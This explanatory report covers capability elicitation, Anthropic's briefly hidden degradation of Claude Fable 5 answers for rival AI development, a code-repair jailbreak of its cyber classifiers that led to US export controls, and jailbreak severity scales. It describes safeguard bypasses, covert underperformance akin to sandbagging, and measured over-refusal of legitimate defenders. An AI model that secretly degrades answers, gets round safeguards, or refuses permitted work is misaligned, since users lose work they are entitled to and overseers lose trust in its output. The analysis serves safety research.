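Fine-tuning is a useful test only if it can uncover hidden skills. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether it can by hiding skills in models themselves. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it did not. The researchers therefore knew that the skill was present, and how good it was, even when a model seemed incompetent without the password.

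A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore full performance without the password. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, including some with different passwords. Reinforcement learning often worked too when the researchers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's own attempts. They warned that fine-tuning may be less reliable without good demonstrations, for example when the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing them.

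In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made hidden skills harder to recover than in earlier work by locking models with a method based on Circuit Breakers, which the scoping study also used. Prompting still recovered the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. Exploit writing is programming, so a tester who tried a hundred prompts on Opus 4.7 and got poor exploits would have learned little about whether the skill was gone.

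Anthropic could run this test on Opus 5 because it has the weights, which outsiders lack. It could use successful attempts by Mythos 5 as demonstrations, avoiding the shortage of demonstrations that Greenblatt and colleagues worried about. If training on a few dozen of them raised Opus 5 from 52% to nearly 88% on Firefox flaws it had not seen, that would suggest that lack of practice had mainly hidden the skill rather than prevented it from developing. Anthropic has used fine-tuning to bring out stealthy behavior in Opus 4.8, but the cyber section of the Opus 5 card reports no comparable experiment on exploits.

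### What a prompt can and cannot restore

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can only draw on abilities the model already has. If the model can write an exploit but has been trained to refuse, a differently worded prompt may get past the refusal. But if training never gave it the ability to plan and debug an exploit, it will still answer badly when a jailbreak gets it to comply.

The line is less sharp for facts than for skills. A user can paste a manual into the prompt, and an agent can look things up, run its code and learn from the error messages. Suppose the assistant that must not discuss cooking had never read a recipe. It would still know that heat softens starch and that water boils at 100 degrees. It could probably work out how to boil a potato from a few hints, but a soufflé would be much harder.

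Exploit writing is hard to leave out of training for the same reason. It mostly requires skills that developers want a programming model to have, such as reading unfamiliar code, tracking what is in memory, and testing and revising guesses. As general training improves these skills, the specialized part that the model lacks becomes a smaller share of the job.

Cyber skill seems to have risen even in models that Anthropic did not train for cyber work. On ExploitBench, Claude Sonnet 5 never achieved full control, Opus 4.8 did so twice, and Opus 5, the most capable of the three, did so 99 times. Opus 5 came out eight weeks after Opus 4.8, and in that time the rate of working Firefox exploits rose from 8.8% to 52.4% with no deliberate cyber training, not far behind Mythos Preview's 70.8% in April. Anthropic attributes the rise to general capability. Incidental security material in the training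 data might have contributed, but the rise is so large that avoiding cyber training seems unlikely to do more than delay these skills.

Because Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 on some tests, Anthropic released it with classifiers much like Fable 5's rather than relying on its lack of practice at cyber tasks. The classifiers let users search source code for flaws, but block exploit writing, penetration testing and searching compiled programs for flaws. These safeguards held up well against outside testers working on an earlier version. Trajectory Labs completed one forbidden task in about 100 hours, using prompts specific to that task. 10a Labs found no working jailbreak in about 16 hours, and Gray Swan's automated attacker failed every task with 150 attempts at each. Opus 5.5, released later, was the first Opus model to launch with the same class of cyber safeguards as Fable 5.1.

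## Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on language-model development

When Claude Fable 5's classifiers block a request about hacking or biology, the user sees a notice. But Anthropic originally chose to make the model's answers worse for people using it to develop rival AI systems, without telling them. It disclosed this on June 9, 2026, the day it released the model, and announced the next day that it would stop hiding the practice from those users.

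### What Anthropic disclosed and then changed

The safeguard covered requests aimed at developing frontier language models, the most capable of their time. Anthropic's examples were building pipelines for a model's first training, building infrastructure to train across many machines, and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors, or using *parameter-efficient fine-tuning* (PEFT), which trains a small set of extra weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

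Customers could easily have missed the disclosure of these limits. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it was a short passage in a 319-page system card. The launch announcement listed only three kinds of request that Fable 5 would hand to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). It said users would be told each time. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a post written the day after the release, calls the omission of the fourth category, language-model development, "quite misleading". That seems fair, since anyone who read only the announcement would have expected a notice with every intervention.

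Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development, and particularly about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but they mostly restrain companies that intend to follow them. A technical limit would also affect the companies most willing to break the terms.

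Researchers and developers objected within hours. Anthropic reversed course late on the evening after the release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. It published a revised system card on June 11. The table compares the revised card with the original wording, which *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes in full.

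| | June 9 | June 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged request | Fable 5 answers, less effectively | Opus 4.8 answers in Anthropic's apps; developers using the programming interface (API) get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback |
| What the user learns | Nothing | That a block occurred, and which model answered |
| Examples of forbidden work | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, chip design | The same |
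| Estimated reach | About 0.03% of traffic | No estimate |
| Work that should be unaffected | The vast majority of coding | The vast majority of AI development and research |

Anthropic probably removed the 0.03% estimate because it did not apply to the new classifier. It also removed a remark that recent models can accelerate their own development, which had been part of its original justification. A changelog at the front of the card lists the main edits, but someone who reads only the revised card will learn little about the first safeguard beyond a mention of "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" in a section on model welfare.

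### How to weaken an answer

Users can easily recognize a refusal. If the assistant that must not discuss cooking declines to give a recipe, the user can look elsewhere. If it instead gives a recipe with a step missing and the dish fails, the user may think the oven is at fault.

Anthropic did not say which of its three methods it had used. All three depend on detecting the requests that should get weaker answers. They also leave the model's original weights unchanged, so the model keeps the skill.

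Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. For example, the system might add an instruction to give only general advice, which would work like a system prompt that the user cannot see. This is probably the easiest method to discover, because the model's answer might refer to the instruction.

A steering vector acts on the model's activations, so the model has no instruction to repeat. But its effects can be hard to confine. O'Brien and colleagues found that steering a model towards refusal also made it worse at mathematics.

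PEFT produces an add-on that the system can switch on for some requests and leave off for others. In a common version, the add-on to a weight matrix $W$ is the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A developer could train $A$ and $B$ to make the model imitate a weaker one on a particular subject, much as the password-locked models imitated weaker models.

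None of these methods requires deliberate mistakes in the answers. Anthropic wrote that Claude would still respond helpfully and that the company expected little effect on anything except frontier development. But some critics called the policy "secret sabotage", and users reasonably wondered whether Fable might put subtle bugs in their code. Anthropic published no examples of weakened answers, so it is unclear how bad they were.

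### Would silence make jailbreaks harder?

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* mostly criticizes the policy but gives a serious security argument for keeping the safeguards silent. Adaptive attacks need feedback from each attempt. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for example, relies on learning whether a classifier has flagged each prompt. A visible notice gives the attacker that information immediately. If the answer is only slightly worse and there is no notice, the attacker has to judge its quality, and a single answer is poor evidence because a model's answers vary anyway.

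A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the model completes a task with probability $p_1$ normally and $p_2$ when the safeguard weakens it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about this many attempts in each condition:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 50% takes about 384 attempts, compared with one if the system displays a notice. Detecting a fall from 60% to 20% takes about 20. Mild weakening is therefore much harder to detect, but it leaves a rival with most of the model's help, and a safeguard strong enough to deny that help would be easier to notice.

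The calculation also assumes that each attempt either succeeds or fails. AI development often gives more informative results, such as how fast a program runs on a chip, which could reveal a difference after fewer attempts. But a bad decision about training data might become apparent only after an expensive training run, so hiding the limits would offer more protection in such work.

Anthropic might notice repeated testing, since it could look for organizations sending many similar requests. But engineers also repeat similar requests when tuning a program, so the testing would not necessarily stand out.

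One commenter on the post argued that Chinese developers would learn to recognize the weakened answers within hours and treat them as refusals. Another doubted this, because an attacker who had never seen Fable's full performance on AI research would have nothing to compare the answers with. Even if the first commenter is right, a rival who recognizes the weakened answers must still find a way to get full-strength ones to defeat the safeguard.

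The post also raises the question of why Anthropic didn't use silent weakening against cyberattacks, if it resists jailbreaks so well. One likely reason is that an attacker can test whether an exploit works, and so get the feedback that silent weakening would otherwise hide. Another is the risk to defenders. If Fable quietly did a poor job of checking a hospital's software for flaws, the hospital might think the software was safe.

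Anthropic explained the hidden safeguards partly in terms of speed, in a statement Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that "visible safeguards can be probed", so they must be robust, which takes time. It said invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. This is consistent with the security argument, because developers must leave a wider margin around a boundary that attackers can see. But nobody seems to have published a test of whether hiding the safeguards made Fable harder to jailbreak.

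### No published test of the steering

There seems to be no published test of whether the hidden safeguard made Fable worse at frontier language-model development, left related work unaffected, or still worked when users reworded their requests.

The 0.03% figure is an estimate of how much traffic the safeguard would affect. It does not measure how many of the affected requests concerned frontier development. If frontier development made up only 0.01% of traffic, at least two-thirds of the interventions would be mistakes.

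Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the limits increased "apparent distress" in Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, because they caused repeated reasoning failures. The launched version did not increase it. This suggests that the prototypes had a substantial effect and that Anthropic reduced at least one side effect. The measurements do not show how much the launched version weakened answers about training infrastructure, or whether it also weakened answers about other large computing systems.

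Anthropic already had tests that might have shown what the hidden safeguard did. One measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5 achieved an average speedup of 69.61 times, compared with 32.64 for Opus 4.8. Running this test with and without the safeguard could have measured its effect, provided the detector treated training a small model as frontier work.

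A good score from Fable 5 itself would be informative about the hidden safeguard only if the safeguard had been active during the test. Fable ranked first on FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long engineering problems that includes designing new methods for training models. Anthropic says Fable's scores reflect its production safeguards, but it does not give separate results for those problems or say whether the hidden safeguard affected any of them.

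#### What outsiders could have measured

A general benchmark would almost certainly not have revealed the safeguard. Even if the safeguard had ruined every answer it affected, the model's score on a test with the same mix of requests as ordinary traffic would have fallen by at most 0.03 percentage points.

A better test for outsiders would have been to give Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 two matched sets of tasks, one on training infrastructure for language models and one on similar systems for other purposes. If Fable led by 15 points on the ordinary systems but only 2 on the training systems, that would have been suspicious. It would not have been proof, because the two models might have had different strengths and outsiders could not turn the safeguard off to check.

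Individual users had even less chance of noticing the hidden limits. After the reversal, one commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* described being visibly switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The answers were good enough that the commenter would not have detected the switch without the notice.

This makes undisclosed steering very difficult to verify. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that a company could introduce such changes quickly, apply them to a small group or even one person, and then remove them. It also points to a conflict with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how the model should behave, which is separate from the constitutions used to train the classifiers. Under the constitution, Claude should be open about any way it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging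 its response". Training a model to be open about its shortcomings is of limited use if the system around it can secretly make its answers worse.

Forethought proposes that companies promise not to make hidden, selective changes of this kind, and that they publish standards for the whole system as well as the model. Employees could then report violations. These promises would still depend on people inside the company, and Forethought accepts that third parties should eventually verify them.

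### Visible blocks also distorted the benchmarks

Even the safeguards users could see made Fable hard to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that independent testers had to decide what to do when Fable handed a question to Opus 4.8 or refused it.

Fable's benchmark scores could depend heavily on how refusals were counted. Vals AI tested it on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, Fable scored 93.18% and ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. But its score on the overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

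Artificial Analysis ranked Fable first in its Intelligence Index with a score of 64.9, which included fallback answers from Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators separated the two models' results. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Testers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could miss these switches because the tool recorded them in a separate log, not in the answer.

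Anthropic had similar trouble with its own tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests programming in a command-line environment, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable handed over to Opus during 20.9% of the trials. If those handovers caused the whole gap between Fable and Mythos, they lowered scores on the affected trials by an average of about 18 points, much more than the overall difference of 5.3 points between Mythos and Opus. Mythos may have had a particular advantage on those tasks, or changing models halfway through may have made them harder. Some of the gap could also be chance. On ProgramBench, which tests reconstructing programs from their compiled form, Anthropic gave no separate score for Fable because the cyber classifiers block the central task.

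The biology and cyber classifiers probably caused most of these distortions, but testers could identify the affected answers and report more than one score. If Fable had silently weakened its answers, testers would have had no reliable way to tell which ones were affected.

The ARC Prize Foundation did not run its verified tests of abstract reasoning on Fable because it did not want to expose its private questions. Anthropic required all Fable users to let it keep their prompts and the model's replies for 30 days.

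Visible blocks also let outsiders measure false positives. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* did this with harmless academic questions, using Opus 4.8 for comparison. It warns that the results are only a snapshot, because Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model. Understanding AI saw such a change when the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8 one day but got a normal answer the next.

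### The objections and Anthropic's defense

Users can't report an invisible safeguard's mistakes to the developer if they don't know it has affected their requests. Users often reported wrongful refusals by earlier Claude models, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* credits that feedback with improving the classifiers. An invisible safeguard could also gradually cover more kinds of work without users being able to tell that it was causing their worse results.

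Safety researchers had particular reason to worry, because they also train and modify language models and the line between their work and frontier development is unclear. The post's author asked many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard, so they were reluctant to use Fable at all. The policy could therefore slow down safety research even if the detector never flagged a safety researcher.

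Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that his main objection was the loss of trust. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic did not use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly. Anthropic soon did so, and Lambert welcomed the quick change but said it did not fully repair the trust.

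Other critics thought Anthropic was protecting its market position. Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told his followers the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding others back. He proposed instead that the leading laboratory agree not to use its top model for frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it (Fortune, 2026).

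Howard and Anthropic disagree about which kind of progress is more dangerous. Howard's proposal would slow down the leading company, while Anthropic wanted to avoid helping companies that might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on it being a safer developer than the rivals it restricts, and those rivals have little reason to accept that it is. The advantage Anthropic kept for itself seems to have been limited. It reported that AI assistance was meaningfully speeding up its work but had not come close to doubling its overall rate of progress.

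Another reason the revised card gives for limiting rivals' use of Fable is that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI companies, and the risk is lower if they rely on it less. The restriction discourages that reliance best if the companies know about it, because a company is unlikely to avoid a model whose weakness it has not noticed.

In Anthropic's defense, it disclosed that the safeguard existed and what it was for. The policy was also narrower than a general ban on AI research, and the company's concern about reckless developers may still be valid even though the policy also helped its business. But Anthropic soon stopped defending the secrecy, and a spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible classifiers.

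### How the visible version has worked

The restriction on language-model development still exists and also applies to Fable 5.1, released in September. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the restriction covers a narrow set of tasks, including distributed training infrastructure, chip design, and writing low-level code for certain non-standard chips. In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice when the model changes, and a label identifies the model that answered. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and other material the model reads, so they can block a request because of text the user did not write.

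The API gives developers a specific refusal category, "frontier_llm". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says this category covers requests that could help to develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, and acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. The description does not mention the safety concern that Anthropic emphasized in June.

Now that the safeguard is visible, attackers can again tell when it has been triggered. Anthropic now charges for requests that this classifier blocks before the model has written anything, in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round it. The charge may not discourage a wealthy rival. At the launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 100,000 blocked requests of 400 tokens each would cost $400, though long requests with a lot of code would cost much more.

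Anthropic justifies the charge by saying that, as of September 2026, this category has one of its lowest false positive rates. Its developer documentation refers instead to low *volumes* of false positives, which is a weaker claim, because a classifier that rarely flags anything will produce few false positives even if most of its flags are wrong. Anthropic gives no figure for how often a flag on machine-learning researchers' work is a mistake, which those researchers would want to know.

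## The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Two days after Anthropic promised to stop hiding its limits on AI development work, it had to cut off every customer's access to Claude Fable 5 because of export controls that the US government imposed on June 12, 2026. The government had learned of a way round the model's cyber safeguards. The technique was a basic jailbreak, a request in ordinary words. People who have studied it still disagree about whether it was dangerous and whether it was a jailbreak at all.

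### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic had expected attacks on the model's cyber safeguards. In the month before the June 9 launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them. The safeguards combined trained refusals with classifiers that passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went only to a small number of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

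UK AISI's own account was less reassuring. On launch day, Xander Davies, who leads its red team (which attacks models to test them), wrote that the team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that within hours the team had found a technique that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the technique sometimes worked on malicious tasks that took several steps and used tools.

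Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a different bypass and reported it to the company. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on June 11, during a scheduled call about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

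At 1 p.m. on June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies this as an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs an export license.

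The letter required a license before any foreign national, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, could use either model. It did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

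### Asking for a repair instead of a review

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the firm's founder, Katie Moussouris, gives the fullest public description of Amazon's findings. Anthropic had asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when they asked for that instead. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

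The refusal evidently depended on how the user described the work, much as refusals in earlier experiments depended on tense or role-play. But using the past tense disguises a harmful request, whereas most people who ask a model to repair their code simply want it repaired.

Defensive and offensive security work both begin with finding a flaw. A repair also shows where the flaw was, and a script that tests the repair may have to trigger the flaw in the old version, which is part of what an exploit does. The two kinds of work clearly differ only when someone uses the flaw to steal data or take control of a machine.

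Amazon's test covered three of the four categories that Anthropic uses to sort cyber requests. Fixing simple or already identified flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other models can also find is low-risk dual use, so it would have been reasonable for a classifier given only the opening request to allow it. Developing exploits is high-risk dual use, which Fable's classifiers should block. The exploit demonstration was therefore a failure under Anthropic's rules, although its importance depends on how much it would help an attacker.

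### The government's case

Lutnick's letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Freifeld of Reuters, who saw a copy. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, and David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, argued publicly that bypassing Fable's guardrails could therefore give anyone the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners. He also said that a way to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). His argument is hard for Anthropic to dismiss because the company had itself said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release.

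The argument works only if the bypass gave access to abilities that other public models lack. Administration officials said it did, telling Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. No public evidence supports a claim that broad, and both Anthropic and Moussouris describe a much more limited bypass.

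The government seems never to have published its technical evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), S&P Global (2026) reports. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original safeguards, which Amazon got past, and the repaired ones, and agree that both are extraordinarily strong.

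Officials may also have had reasons unrelated to Amazon's report. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the decision to suspicions that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency pushed for emergency controls before Fable was released. The controls are therefore poor evidence of how serious the jailbreak was.

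The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. Sacks said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and a senior official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no technical details and that the company never refused to fix anything. These accounts overlap more than they seem to, because Anthropic did leave the model running when asked to remove it, and mainly argued that there was little to fix.

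### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic called the bypass "narrow" and "non-universal", and said that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had all found them. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

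Many security professionals took Anthropic's side. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and that about 100 people had signed it by June 15. The signers argued that models like Mythos were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that removing them hurt defenders while attackers could use something else. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signers had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is useful evidence about what other models can do, but not about what Amazon found.

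"Not uniquely good" is also too strong a claim about writing exploits, since Mythos 5 was about ten times as likely as Opus 4.8 to write a working one in Anthropic's Firefox test.

More importantly, Amazon's examples may have been too easy to show what the bypass could do. If a flaw is simple enough for Opus 4.8 to find, Fable finding it too doesn't show whether the same request would have uncovered a difficult one. The models do differ, since Mythos 5 found flaws about twice as often as Opus 4.8 in the OSS-Fuzz test.

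Anthropic could measure this by asking the original version of Fable to repair programs with flaws that Opus 4.8 misses. If Fable repaired about as many as Mythos 5, the bypass would have exposed nearly the full ability to find flaws. If it did no better than Opus 4.8, Anthropic would be right that the technique exposed nothing specific to Mythos. No one seems to have published such a test. Anthropic's claim is well supported for the flaws in Amazon's report, but is only a guess about harder ones.

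UK AISI's finding may have been the more worrying of the two, since Davies described the answers as malicious. Yet Anthropic wrote on June 12 that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either benign answers or minor findings. Both statements could be true if the malicious answers gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, or if Anthropic did not count UK AISI's work among those disclosures. The organizations' public statements don't show whether either explanation is correct.

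### The safety margin

Anthropic's explanation of the bypass depends on the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. Classifiers make mistakes near their boundary, and the margin means that most of those mistakes let through requests that didn't need blocking. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

Suppose 100,000 programming requests include 10 from attackers. One classifier setting catches 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other requests, or about 500. A stricter setting catches all 10 but wrongly flags 2%, or about 2,000. Blocking the last two attackers therefore means blocking about 1,500 more harmless requests. That might be justified if either attacker could shut down a power grid, but not if both could get the same help from another model.

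The margin also affects what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as minor because it unblocked only requests in the margin, whereas a *narrow harmful* jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behavior. A larger margin allows more minor jailbreaks, because the model officially refuses more harmless work. It can therefore make a model safer while increasing the number of jailbreaks that people report. An official who hears only that someone has broken a dangerous model's safeguards can't tell which kind of jailbreak it was.

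The exploit demonstration does not fit neatly into the minor group, because exploit development lies beyond the margin. Anthropic's answer is that weaker models could write the same demonstration. Anthropic is judging the demonstration by the harm done, but the classifier's boundary mostly follows the type of work. Amazon did get past the margin in this one case if the demonstration is judged by type of work.

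In the same month, an AI researcher claimed a separate jailbreak after persuading Fable to continue when it had refused in conversation. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the safety systems, because the classifiers operate separately from the model. That argument does not apply to Amazon's technique, which got its answers despite the classifiers.

### The repair

Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior described in Amazon's report, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defense. Within weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker.

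Her second prediction was right. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it gave no figure. In its July list of intended behavior, Anthropic still classes debugging and fixing simple flaws as benign and describes blocks on them as probable mistakes, so the new classifier made Fable worse at following that list.

The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. Similarly, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests nearly eliminated the past-tense attack, but that result doesn't show how the model would handle other rewordings. A classifier may generalize better if its training covers the underlying work, but Anthropic has published no test of this fix on other ways of asking for the same thing. Such a test would also need to include harmless code repairs, because a classifier could reach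 100% by blocking every request that included code.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris called the result "friendly fire". She argued that attackers can use foreign and open models, while most organizations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She also expected other American developers to make their models refuse more to avoid export controls of their own. Her argument is strongest for work that Fable does much better than Opus 4.8. For an easy repair, the defender loses little when Opus 4.8 takes over.

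Anthropic has not reported an improvement to the cyber classifier comparable to its August retraining of Fable's biology classifier.

### How often models refuse defenders

The best measurement of this problem predates Fable. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a Scale Labs study of 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, so any refusal was a mistake.

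The models refused 12.2% of the requests outright, or roughly 290. That excludes answers that were too vague to act on. The rate varied greatly with the task:

| Defensive task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways to attack a system) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Requests were 2.72 times as likely to be refused when they contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass". Defenders need these words to describe what is happening to their systems, and a system that reacts to vocabulary will also refuse a student who names an attack. Amazon's researchers found the opposite problem, because a request for repairs needs none of these words and such a system will help an attacker who avoids them.

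However, vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because keywords alone predicted individual refusals poorly in the longer paper on the same study. Requests with attack words may also have asked for riskier work, so the 2.72 figure is only an association. Measuring the effect of the words themselves would require pairs of requests that differ only in vocabulary.

Telling the model that the work was authorized did not help either. When Campbell's team removed such statements from requests that models had refused, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A model can't verify a claim of authorization, and an attacker can make the same claim. Campbell suggests that the system should supply authorization outside the text of the request. Similarly, Anthropic expects to block high-risk work in Fable until it has better controls for limiting access to known good users.

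These rates don't apply directly to Fable. The study tested earlier models, and a refusal left the defender without an answer, whereas Fable's users can get one from Opus 4.8. On the other hand, Fable had an unusually large safety margin and then a classifier that flagged even more coding work. Running the 2,390 requests through Fable before and after the repair would show how much the change hindered defenders.

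### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide whether the bypass was serious. People who report jailbreaks often face the same problem. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and has reported jailbreaks to many developers, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

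In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other models.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or kinds of attack on which the same technique works.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
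- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Graders may raise the final level for special reasons, such as a weakness that nobody can fix soon, but may not lower it.

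The Frontier Model Forum released the first version of its own scale in November. Kumari says it is meant to provide a common method for measuring attempts to bypass cyber safeguards. The criteria are nearly the same, but breadth is now "capability scope" and the last two are called ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Each gets a score from 0 to 3. Capability gain again matters most, setting both a floor and a ceiling for the rest, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

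Neither Anthropic nor the Forum seems to have published a score for Amazon's technique. The estimates below apply the Forum's scale to the public facts.

| Criterion | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Estimate for this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | Abilities similar to the model without safeguards | 0 for the flaws Amazon reported; unknown for harder ones |
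| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack | 1, since it worked on several programs but always for the same kind of work |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual guidance from an expert | A novice can carry out an automated attack | 1, since the request was simple but the later steps were manual |
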